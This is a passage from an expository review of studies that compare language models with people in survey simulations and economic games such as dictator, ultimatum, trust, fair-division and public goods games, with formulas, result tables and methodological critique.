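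Williams and colleagues drew 500 answers to each World Values Survey question for every group. The links between questions in two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.999, so the human pattern is very stable. The figure was only 0.16 for Phi-3 with persona prompts and 0.09 for OpinionGPT. Averaging the questions into 12 broad topics raised Phi-3's figure to 0.24 and lowered OpinionGPT's to about zero. Persona prompts also made answers less varied, often reducing a group to a single stereotypical reply, while OpinionGPT often exaggerated the disagreement within a group.

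Larger models than Phi-3 may do better. Williams and colleagues suggest showing the model its earlier answers as it works through the questionnaire, which would let researchers calculate the links between one simulated person's opinions. It would still be worth checking separately whether the model's answers have the same distribution as people's answers, but *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) points out that a match doesn't show whether the model assigned the right answers to the right people.

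### What post-training does to a simulation

A base model is a text predictor that has not yet had post-training. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested whether base models or assistants are more like people. They built Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments. It contains 25.9 million responses by 208,021 people. A model reads the transcript of a session and receives a penalty of −log *p* for each response, where *p* is the probability it gave to the response the person actually made. The penalty is 0.51 if *p* is 0.6, and 2.30 if *p* is 0.1.

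Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions, and the base model predicted people better in almost every pair. The average gap between base and post-trained versions was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These gaps are slight, since researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small, but they have grown. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

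SimBench seems to contradict this, because among models with more than 10 billion parameters, those trained to follow instructions scored higher than their base versions. Part of the explanation is how much people disagree. Hu and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy,

−Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ / log *R*,

where *p*ₖ is the share of people who give answer *k* and *R* is the number of options. It is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when people split evenly. Instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised scores by up to 40 points on questions with low entropy. The benefit disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8 and turned into a loss above that. The 60/20/10/10 question has an entropy of 0.79, so people have to be quite divided before instruction tuning does harm.

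Hu and colleagues also read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters, but asked the tuned models to state percentages. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asking for percentages instead of a single answer reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between models' and people's answers to World Values Survey questions from 0.23–0.38 to about 0.04. Tuned models can describe a variety of opinion that their own choices don't show, so some of their advantage in SimBench may come from their ability to follow a request for percentages.

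Hu and colleagues explain the loss of variety by what each stage of training penalises. Training on text minimises

Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is how often people write each continuation and *q* is the probability the model gives it. If *q* is close to zero for something people often write, that term becomes huge, so the model has to leave some probability on every common answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback minimises a similar sum with the roles reversed,

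Σ *q* log(*q*/*σ*),

where *σ* is a distribution that favours highly rated replies. An answer with *q* = 0 adds nothing to this sum, so the model can drop a perfectly good answer without any penalty. When Hu and colleagues separated the effects statistically, lost variety cost tuned models 1.7 points, while everything else about the tuning gained them 6.5.

Post-training reduces the variety of a model's answers, but Binz and colleagues found that it also makes the model's most likely answer match people's less often. This would not happen if post-training only made models more certain. The drop was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. People make systematic mistakes in reasoning tasks, and developers train models to avoid them.

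Too little variety in a model's answers also distorts simulated experiments. Researchers often report the effect of a treatment as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If a treatment shifts people's answers by 0.5 points and the standard deviation is 1, *d* is 0.5. If a model's answers shift by the same 0.5 points but their standard deviation is 0.2, *d* is 2.5, five times too large. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) found such errors in three frontier models, whose *d* differed from the human *d* by 1.25 to 3.90 on average. In one study, these models gave identical answers within each condition. A much smaller Qwen model was off by 0.80.

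Further training can also help. Centaur, which was trained on an earlier, smaller version of Psych-201, predicted people's behaviour 0.28 standard deviations better on tasks outside its training data. Huang, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two other models on games, questionnaires and research abstracts. This improved the models' match with distributions of human responses by 46% to 63%, but improved their predictions of individuals by only 4% to 12%.

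### The case for simulation and the case against

Simulation is most useful when an experiment on people would be slow, expensive or impossible. Binz and colleagues mention forecasting how the public will respond to a policy before it takes effect, and training psychiatrists on simulated patients. A simulation is only useful for these purposes if it is accurate in situations that researchers have not yet tested on people.

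Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, tested whether profiles based on people's past play help a language model simulate human behaviour in unfamiliar games. One model read the records of people who had played public goods games and rated each player on up to 30 features. Another model used these profiles to play games with different rules, and the researchers compared the results with those of new human players. On their scale, 0 is the score of an uninformed guess and 100 is the match expected from a second sample of people. The simulation scored −1 without a profile, −9 with backstories built from social and demographic details, and 65.5 with a single feature, how sharply a player cuts contributions after others behave badly.

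One-feature profiles also worked best in a bargaining game and a strategic guessing game, and longer profiles brought no clear benefit. Profiles from one type of game sometimes worsened predictions for another, so a researcher can't assume that a profile will work in other types of game. The method also needs human data to begin with, in this case from 3,691 players.

These results suggest that the usual persona prompt contains the wrong information. When Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results to their transcripts, predictions of individual responses changed by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. The transcripts already included each person's earlier choices, which may have contained most of the information the model could use. For whole groups, *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that minimal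 demographic details were often enough to approximate the distribution of answers, and that adding personas built from unrelated data did not reliably help.

A more modest use is to try out a questionnaire before giving it to people. In a preregistered test, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared simulated answers to 22 questions with the answers people later gave. The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but did much worse at ranking them by how much people disagreed (0.31). The distributions of simulated and human answers differed significantly for 20 of the 22 questions. A survey designer could use such a simulation to spot a question with an extreme average, but not to predict which questions will divide people.

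The case against simulation is that it fails most often where people's answers would be most informative. The evidence so far suggests larger errors for religious and political groups, contested questions, and choices as opposed to opinions. An organisation would also have to ask some members of a particular group to find out how large the errors are for that group. Hu and colleagues also object that people who take part in surveys influence the decisions that follow, and that marginalised communities would lose that influence if a model answered for them, even if its predictions improved.

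## Dividing money in dictator, ultimatum and trust games

In the dictator game, people with 100 points to share with a stranger give away about 28 on average. Many language models give away close to half, and a few give nothing. In Bin Tareaf's comparison, no model's gifts matched the human benchmark. An even split is hard to interpret because the model gives up no real money and very different preferences can lead to the same choice.

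### A Turing test based on games

The best-known early comparison is *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024). It compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, with 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students who had played the games on a teaching platform. Each model played each role 30 times in separate sessions.

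GPT-4 offered exactly half every time, both as dictator and as proposer in the ultimatum game. As responder, it most often said it would accept as little as $1 out of $100, which fewer than a fifth of people would do. In the trust game it usually sent about half of its money, while people tended to send either much less or everything.

The paper's main result was that GPT-4 passed a Turing test. In Alan Turing's original proposal, an interrogator converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Mei and colleagues instead drew one of the model's choices and one person's choice at random and checked which was more common among people. Averaged over all the games, GPT-4's choice was more common in 45.2% of comparisons, less common in 31.3%, and tied in the rest. GPT-3.5 lost more of these comparisons than it won.

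Like the per-person agreement score, this test can favour a model that always makes the same choice over one that varies as people do. Suppose half of all people give half, 30% give nothing and 20% give a quarter. A model that always gives half would tie with the first group and beat everyone else. A model that copied the human distribution exactly would win 31% of the time and lose 31%. Mei and colleagues acknowledge this bias in a footnote and add that an interrogator who knew how the unvarying model played could identify it every time.

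In later experiments, other models also passed the test without matching the variety of people's choices. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran the same games with models from five developers. Llama 3.1 405B won 46.4% of its comparisons, but no model came close to the human distribution. An old version of GPT-3.5 came nearest, probably because its choices were more varied. Wang and colleagues repeated four of the games with newer models. As a share of the available range, the standard deviation of choices was 0.231 for people, 0.218 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.054 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o passed the test in every game, while Llama 3.1 8B failed in two despite varying almost as much as people.

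Mei and colleagues also looked for a goal that would explain the models' choices. They supposed that a player maximises

*b* × (own payoff) + (1 − *b*) × (partner's payoff),

and found that *b* = 0.5 fitted the models best and *b* = 0.6 fitted people best. In the dictator game, however, the two payoffs always add up to the same total, so a player with *b* = 0.5 would be indifferent between all possible gifts. Explaining an even split requires a formula in which inequality itself matters. Mei and colleagues tried one based on square roots of the payoffs, and economists at the Federal Reserve later used a better-known alternative.

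### The Federal Reserve study

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that anyone can download, most with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. In the paper's version of the dictator game, the second player can refuse the offer, but the first player then keeps the whole pot.

As a check, the researchers used a "pie game", in which one player divides the pot and the other chooses which part to take. An even split is therefore best for a selfish divider as well as a fair one. The models offered close to half, which suggests that they could follow instructions of this kind.

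The researchers described the dictator game in three ways. The prompt asked the model to advise "Player A", to play as Player A in a story told in the third person, or to play directly, addressed as "you". The table gives the average offers implied by the paper's regressions for prompts that didn't ask for a reason.

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Playing as "you" |
|---|---|---|---|
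| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Cook and colleagues conclude that most models favour a roughly even split. Eight models do so when they play as Player A, but only four do when the prompt says "you", and only three when they give advice. Both Mistral Small models and Llama 4 Scout advised Player A to keep nearly everything, but gave away about half when they played as Player A. The size of the pot made almost no difference.

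Some of the generosity may come from confusing this game with the ultimatum game. When the researchers asked for reasons, Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, but here Player A would do even better if the offer were refused. When the researchers disguised the game as a currency trade, both Llama 4 models offered nothing.

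Personas had little effect on most models. Cook and colleagues tried 60 personas, and differences between them explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% for each of the other models in that test. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) studied an earlier generation of models and found that the effect of a persona in dictator games varied between models without a clear pattern.

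### What an even split reveals

Cook and colleagues explain the offers with a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. If a player receives *x* and the other player receives *y*, the first player's utility is

*U* = *x* − *α* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* × max(*x* − *y*, 0).

The envy parameter *α* measures how much the player dislikes having less than the other, and the guilt parameter *β* how much the player dislikes having more. (Cook and colleagues use the two letters the other way round.)

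A dictator who gives away a share *p* of the pot keeps 1 − *p*. For gifts up to one half, the dictator is ahead by 1 − 2*p*, so

*U* = (1 − *p*) − *β*(1 − 2*p*) = (1 − *β*) + (2*β* − 1)*p*.

This is a straight line with slope 2*β* − 1. If *β* is below one half, every extra point given away lowers utility, and the dictator keeps everything. If *β* is above one half, every extra point raises utility until the shares are equal. Beyond that,

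*U* = (1 − *p*) − *α*(2*p* − 1),

which always falls as *p* rises, so the dictator never gives more than half.

With a pot of 100 points and *β* = 0.3, keeping everything is worth 100 − 30 = 70 and an even split is worth 50. With *β* = 0.6, keeping everything is worth only 40, so the dictator splits evenly, as would a dictator with *β* = 3. An even split therefore shows only that *β* is at least one half.

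To get an estimate anyway, Cook and colleagues allow for randomness by assuming that the chance of each offer is proportional to exp(*U*/*λ*), where a larger *λ* means noisier choices. Their guilt estimates, converted from the logarithms in the paper, range from about 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2, except for Llama 4 Maverick's, which is 0.17. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied. The human estimate, from a meta-study by Nunnari and Pozzi, is about 0.42. Cook and colleagues conclude that nearly all the models dislike inequality more than people do.

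The data can't support such precise figures. In this formula, the probabilities of the different offers depend on only two quantities, which aren't enough to determine three parameters. The first, (2*β* − 1)/*λ*, sets how quickly offers become rarer below one half, and the second, (1 + 2*α*)/*λ*, does the same above it. For Phi 4, the published estimates are equivalent to a guilt of 1.48, an envy of 1.82 and a noise of 0.31, but a guilt of 0.80, an envy of 0.20 and a noise of 0.094 would predict almost the same offers.

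A guilt parameter *β* above 1 would also imply strange behaviour. A player who is ahead and destroys one of their own points loses 1 but reduces the lead by 1, which is worth *β*. If *β* were above 1, the player would therefore choose to destroy money even though nobody else receives it. The dictator game doesn't show that these models would do this. The secure finding is that *β* is above one half for models that usually split evenly, while the average estimate for people is below one half.

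The formula also fits many individual people badly. Without randomness, it predicts that people give either nothing or half, so it can account for a gift of 10% or 30% only as noise.

Researchers can learn more by varying how many points the recipient gets for each point given. If the recipient gets *m* points, giving one point lowers the player's payoff by 1 and their lead by 1 + *m*, so it is worthwhile if the guilt parameter *β* is above 1/(1 + *m*). This threshold is 0.2 when gifts are multiplied by four, 0.5 in an ordinary dictator game, and 0.8 when gifts shrink to a quarter. A player who gives in the ordinary game but keeps everything when gifts shrink to a quarter therefore has a *β* between 0.5 and 0.8.

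In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both of these multipliers to test whether altering a model's internal activity could change its generosity. They compared the activity of Llama 3.1 8B when it was prompted to be generous and when it was prompted to be selfish, and isolated the features that differed. Strengthening the "generous" pattern raised the average amount the model sent in the trust game from 16.4% of its money to 43.2%, and the opposite change lowered it to 2.8%. Gifts, ultimatum offers and public goods contributions moved in the same directions, while answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed. This suggests that the same internal features influence behaviour in several games, at least in this small model.

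### Stakes and the threat of refusal

In the ultimatum game, a proposer has a selfish reason to be generous, because the responder may refuse a low offer. Refusing a given share of the pot costs the responder more as the stakes rise. In 2011, Andersen and colleagues tested the effect of higher stakes with 916 people in villages in northeast India, using pots of 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest pot was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages, so turning down a fifth of it meant losing 320 hours' pay. As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share and responders became less likely to reject low offers.

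Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave the same instructions to ten models and added a pot of 200,000 rupees. They collected 150 answers for each combination of game, pot and starting wealth. The human average in the table comes from Andersen and colleagues' proposers.

| Proposer | Average ultimatum offer | Offers more than it gives as dictator? |
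|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except with the largest pot |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| People in northeast India | 19% | Not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share as the pot grew, and its offers were tiny to begin with. The other models' offers stayed roughly flat or varied without a clear pattern. Nine models offered less when told they already had 493 rupees, though the villagers' earnings before the game had made no significant difference to what they offered.

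The average human offer of 19% is about half the usual one, partly by design. Andersen and colleagues wanted low offers so they could see how responders dealt with them, so the instructions spell out the purely selfish solution, in which responders accept any positive offer and proposers offer as little as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro offer about twice as much as these villagers, but both would fall within the 35% to 45% range that Bin Tareaf's test accepts as human.

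Five models gave more in the dictator game than they offered in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure to distinguish a game in which the other player can retaliate from one in which they can't. The instructions may have contributed, because a model that believed the statement about selfish responders would have no reason to offer more in the ultimatum game. However, this would explain why a model made equal offers in the two games, but not why it offered less in the ultimatum game.

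These results also aren't quite the models' default answers, because every prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. In one condition, the researchers repeated this instruction at the end of the prompt, and seven of the ten models became more generous, including some that were already offering more than the villagers.

### Explaining the differences

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviews 15 studies that compare models with people in strategic games. Teo finds that models are consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to a Nash equilibrium than people. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The review relies on the studies' abstracts, most of which don't give the size of the difference in a comparable form.

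Teo proposes a single explanation for the pattern:

human choice = textbook solution + *δ*, and model's choice = textbook solution.

People can't work out the full solution, so they use rules of thumb, which produce the deviation *δ*. Models' training data contains the solution to every famous game, so they can retrieve it. This works well for games whose difficulty is computational, such as guessing a number that depends on everybody else's guesses, where models come closer than people to the equilibrium.

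This explanation works badly for the dictator game. The textbook solution for a selfish dictator is to give nothing, which takes no effort to work out, and a model that gives half is further from it than the average person. Giving a "fairer" share than people do therefore moves a model away from equilibrium, so the review's pattern is less consistent than it sounds. More reasoning doesn't reliably move models towards the textbook answer either. In Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum game, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, offers 4%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, offers 38%.

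A simpler explanation for the even splits is that models do what people say one ought to do. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated an even split as the most appropriate gift, whether the dictator was a person or a language model. People's own gifts fall well short of half when money is at stake. Post-training, in which raters reward replies they approve of, could easily teach a model to give what people consider appropriate rather than what they actually give. This remains a conjecture until somebody compares the same models' gifts before and after post-training.

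### Trusting and repaying

A player in the trust game may send money out of trust or generosity. To separate these motives, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) adds a dictator game in which the money sent also triples but the receiver can't return any. If a model sends $5 in both games, the possibility of getting money back didn't change how much it sent, so the $5 isn't evidence of trust.

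Without any steering, the small Llama model in the steering experiment gave away 46.4% of the money as dictator but sent only 16.4% in the trust game, where the money would have tripled and some of it might have come back. Its generosity in one game was no guide to its behaviour in the other.

Models and people can also behave alike in one role and differently in the other. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), both sent about half of their points. As receivers, the models returned between 23% and 32%, while people returned 17%. The models look generous compared with these people, but if the two studies measure the same share, the models returned less than Bin Tareaf's human anchor of 37%.

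The amount a model sends can depend on whether its partner is described as an AI user. *Social Priors* (2026) compares models trained on favourable descriptions of AI users with models trained on unfavourable ones. The researchers showed each model a record of ten exchanges in which the partner had always reciprocated. The models trained on favourable descriptions then sent about $8.60 out of $10, whether the partner was described as an AI user or simply as a person. Those trained on unfavourable descriptions sent $7.30 to a person but $3.70 to an AI user with the same record.

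### Dividing things that can't be split

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) studied the sharing of goods that, unlike money, can't always be divided equally, such as a diamond and a barrel of rum. It tested 150 people, most of them from the United States and Canada, and seven models. Participants imagined being one of four pirates who share ten objects, each with a stated value. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the participant, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73. Each model answered the same questions as the people, in the same order.

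A share is proportional if the pirate who receives it values it at a quarter of the total or more, which here means at least $59. A division is envy-free if no pirate prefers another's share to their own. When objects can't be split, an envy-free division may not exist, so economists also use weaker standards. One of these allows a pirate to envy another's share if removing a single object from that share would end the envy.

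People and models ranked these standards in much the same order, but most models were stricter. When divisions were proportional or slightly less than proportional, people who could see everybody's share found their own acceptable 86% of the time, compared with 19% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Across all questions, the models gave the same answer as the matching person 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The larger reasoning models did no better than Phi 4, which has 14 billion parameters.

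In another version, participants could swap their share for another pirate's. When a swap would have benefited both pirates, people swapped less than half the time and every model swapped more than 80% of the time. A substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped the other pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. Han and colleagues see this as a sign that people care about others. Some of these swaps may have been mistakes, since people had to compare several totals and missed many swaps that would have benefited them.

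Phi 4 took part in both this experiment and the Federal Reserve study. It gave away about half of the pot as dictator, but it was significantly more likely than people to make swaps that benefited only itself. A guilt parameter of 1.48 doesn't fit that behaviour. Han and colleagues' analysis of written reasoning suggests why a model might behave so differently. Phi 4 and two DeepSeek models mostly applied a standard of fairness when judging whether a share was acceptable, but they mostly considered their own gain when deciding whether to swap, except where the division was already envy-free.

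If a model with a strict standard negotiates for somebody, it may turn down a division that the person would have accepted, even when no better one is available. Fine-tuning on the human answers didn't solve the problem. Phi 4 improved on some questions only by giving the most common human answer, and Gemma 3 became much worse on questions about swaps.

### Playing for no money

Economists pay participants so that they can control what the participants are trying to achieve, an idea known as induced value theory. Mei and colleagues write that they could not pay the chatbots, so they asked the chatbots how they would behave. A model loses nothing by giving away either 20 rupees or 200,000, so it is not surprising that most models don't respond to stakes as the Indian villagers did.

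Wang and colleagues describe the evidence as inconclusive on how much real payment changes people's choices. The effect seems to depend on the game. In a 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, dictators gave more when the money was imaginary, but ultimatum offers changed little. It makes sense that payment matters more in the dictator game, where generosity has no strategic purpose. If payment does make dictators less generous, the fairest comparison for a model in that game is with unpaid people, and some of the models' extra generosity might disappear in that comparison.

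Wang and colleagues also defend unpaid experiments with models, arguing that payment is partly meant to stop people from answering untruthfully and that a model has no interests of its own that would lead it to do so. They still recommend describing the usual payment scheme, to keep the instructions comparable. Leaving out the description made no substantial difference in their tests of whether models choose consistently, but those tests did not measure generosity. Instructing a model to maximise its imaginary earnings would not make its gifts comparable with people's either, because in the dictator game that means telling it to give nothing.

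Cook and colleagues state that language models don't want anything. They treat a utility function as a compact description of what a model chooses, which can help predict what it will choose next. The description has to hold beyond the prompt that produced it, but the model doesn't have to care about money. Llama 4 Scout offers 1% as an adviser and 45% as a player, so it would need a different utility function for each role.

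The problem is smaller when a model handles somebody else's money, because that person can really lose money even though the model can't. Researchers could set this up in an experiment by paying a person according to the model's choices and telling the model so. An even split would then cost that person half of the pot, and the researchers could ask them whether they would have made the same choice.

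## Contributing to a common pool and cooperating over repeated rounds

When a game has several rounds, each round's choices influence the next, so a model that matches people must make similar first choices and also react to other players as people do. Matching how often people make each choice in each round is not enough. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, prove this with a small example. Two players each choose 0 or 1 in two rounds, and they succeed if their second-round choices agree. Both choose at random in the first round. In the second, Player 1 repeats its choice, and Player 2, who has seen that choice, responds. If people in Player 2's role always copy Player 1 and models always do the opposite, people succeed every time and models never do. Yet in both cases each player chooses 0 and 1 equally often in each round, so a researcher who compared only these frequencies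 would find no difference.

### Twelve small models in repeated games

Bin Tareaf's benchmark, SILICA, compares twelve models with people in five settings: the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, a set of one-off bargaining games, the 11–20 game and the naming game. In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 extra. This tests how many steps ahead a player thinks. In the naming game, 24 players repeatedly meet in random pairs and each propose one of ten names, until nearly all pairs agree. All players in a group are copies of the same model, and nearly every model played each repeated game 30 times under standard conditions. The table gives some of the results.

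| Player | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Public goods, round 1 | Public goods, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20–50% | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 57% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 7% | 50% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 55% | 97% |

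Eight of the eleven models with enough data passed the equivalence test in the first round of the public goods game, but none passed in the last round. People give less as the game goes on, but seven of the models gave more and three gave the same amount as at the start. Only Qwen3 32B gave less, and it had started far below people. In the prisoner's dilemma, ten of the twelve models were above the human range for cooperation and two were below it. The models did better at agreeing on a name. Ten of the twelve usually did so, while human groups always do.

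The agreement in the first round is weaker evidence than it looks. Qwen3 14B's groups contributed exactly half of the endowment on average in every run, which suggests that each copy split its points evenly, as many models do in the dictator game. People also contribute about half on average, but their choices vary much more.

The human range for the prisoner's dilemma also depends on the experiments behind it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses data from people who played 100 rounds with slightly different payoffs. They cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when their partners changed. The players with fixed partners would have failed Bin Tareaf's test, though they still cooperated far less than most of the models, which did so 83% to 100% of the time.

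In Gao and Raffo's comparison, people cooperated about half as often when they could not build a relationship with one partner. Of the five small open models tested, Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Phi's cooperation rate rose from 28% to 50% when its partners changed. Each figure comes from a single 100-round game, so the exact percentages mean little, but none of the five models came close to the human drop.

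Bin Tareaf tested only models that can run on one consumer graphics card, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and he notes that the results don't establish how frontier models behave. Extrapolating to larger models is also unreliable, because contributions don't change consistently with size. Among the Qwen3 models, contributions in the last round fall from 100% at 4 and 8 billion parameters to zero at 32 billion, but in the Qwen2.5 family they rise with size.

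### Why people's contributions fall

Economists measure conditional cooperation, the tendency to contribute if others do, by asking a player how much they would contribute if the others gave nothing on average, then 2 points, then 4, and so on. Suppose that players also follow their answers during the game, so that

contribution = *a* + *b* × (the others' average contribution in the previous round).

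For human conditional cooperators, *b* is typically between 0.5 and 0.7. If everybody in a group has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.7, and they start by giving 10 of their 20 points, they give 8 in the second round, 6.6 in the third and 3.6 in the tenth. Contributions fall even though nobody's preferences change, because each player gives a little less than the others gave in the previous round.

Bin Tareaf tested a rule-based conditional cooperator in the same public goods game, and its contributions fell from 48% of the endowment to 7%. This success is unsurprising because economists derived the idea of conditional cooperation from experiments on people, but it shows that a very simple rule can produce the decline that ten of eleven language models did not reproduce. Another simple program, which learns to repeat choices that have paid off, cooperated 42% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, within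 the human range. But its public goods contributions barely fell, so neither program is a general model of people.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether six sizes of Qwen 2.5 are conditional cooperators. When Teo told the models what the others would give, the slope *b* rose with size, from 0.12–0.23 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.47–0.70 for the 32-billion-parameter model, depending on the temperature. The largest model's answers depended on others' contributions about as much as people's do. But in the ten-round game, average contributions rose at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 points per round, while those of students in St. Gallen fell by 0.91.

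Teo explains this with level-k theory, which sorts players by how many steps ahead they think. In one test, a guessing game, players choose numbers from 0 to 100 and the closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player guesses 50 on average, a level-1 player expects this and guesses 33, and a level-2 player guesses 22. People's guesses are spread over several levels and average about 37. Each Qwen model mostly guessed one or two numbers, and the largest guessed 44.44 (100 × 2/3 × 2/3) at every temperature. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a fixed depth of reasoning for each type of game and doesn't revise it during play.

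A human-like slope with rising contributions doesn't prove this, because whether contributions rise or fall also depends on *a*. With *b* = 0.7 and *a* = 5, a group that starts at 10 points gives 12 in the second round and 16.4 in the tenth, even though every player reacts to the others throughout. The models may be more generous than people at any given level of contributions.

Teo's test of the last round is better evidence for a fixed approach. When the prompt announced the final round, the largest model contributed its usual amount at four of the five temperatures. The description of the game still affected its contributions, which were 1.8 to 3.3 points higher when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds.

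Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, tested whether an instruction could make models conditional cooperators. The researchers told players to contribute about as much as they expected others to. The share of decisions in which players contributed anything rose by 12 percentage points, from 84.8%. In a related experiment, the researchers told each player that it tended to do what people around it were doing. In the first round, before anyone had seen what the others did, average contributions were 7.3 credits, compared with 5.7 without the instruction. Part of the instruction's effect was therefore to make players more generous, whatever the others were doing.

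### When players can punish each other

In Bin Tareaf's version of the game with punishment, each point a player spends on punishment removes three points from the target. In the human studies that Teo cites, the option to punish raised contributions in the last round by about 12 points out of 20.

The option to punish had the reverse effect on several models. Bin Tareaf found that it significantly lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, by up to 53% of the endowment. The more a model spent on punishment, the further its contributions fell. Two Qwen3 models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change. In Teo's experiment, contributions fell at all six model sizes, but only by 0.25 to 2.32 points.

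Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 were already contributing almost everything in the last round without punishment, so their contributions had little room to rise. This doesn't explain why contributions would fall, but it makes the comparison with people less direct, because human groups without punishment end near the bottom of the scale. The link between spending on punishment and falling contributions also doesn't show that the spending causes the fall, since players may also punish more because contributions are falling.

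One possible explanation is the choice of whom to punish. Liu and colleagues found that 52% of punishment was aimed at players who were already contributing at least their group's average. Punished players gave no more in the next round than those who hadn't been punished. Teo's models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters also punished generous players more, while the 32-billion-parameter model punished them less.

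Herrmann and colleagues found that players in some human groups also punish generosity. Teo interprets this partly as retaliation by free riders against cooperators who had punished them. Retaliation doesn't explain the models' behaviour, because being punished in one round had almost no correlation with punishing in the next. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models already tended to punish generous players in the first round.

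More punishment doesn't always reduce contributions. When Liu and colleagues told players that they were willing to spend money to make a point, punishments rose from 6.7 to 22.3 per game. The average contribution rose by 1.45 credits, but the share of decisions in which players contributed anything fell by 2.7 percentage points. The instruction therefore appears helpful if a study measures the credits contributed, but harmful if it measures how often players contribute.

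### Reasoning models and free-riding

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are historical. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in a single round.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
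|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation fell in all four families, but by very different amounts. Claude's hardly changed, so reasoning before answering doesn't by itself make a model a free rider. The reasoning models in the other families may also differ from the ordinary ones in other parts of their training.

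To isolate the effect of reasoning, Li and Shirado made GPT-4o break the decision into steps. Its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step included ensuring its self-interest. If the steps introduced a selfish goal, some of the drop came from that goal rather than from more careful thought.

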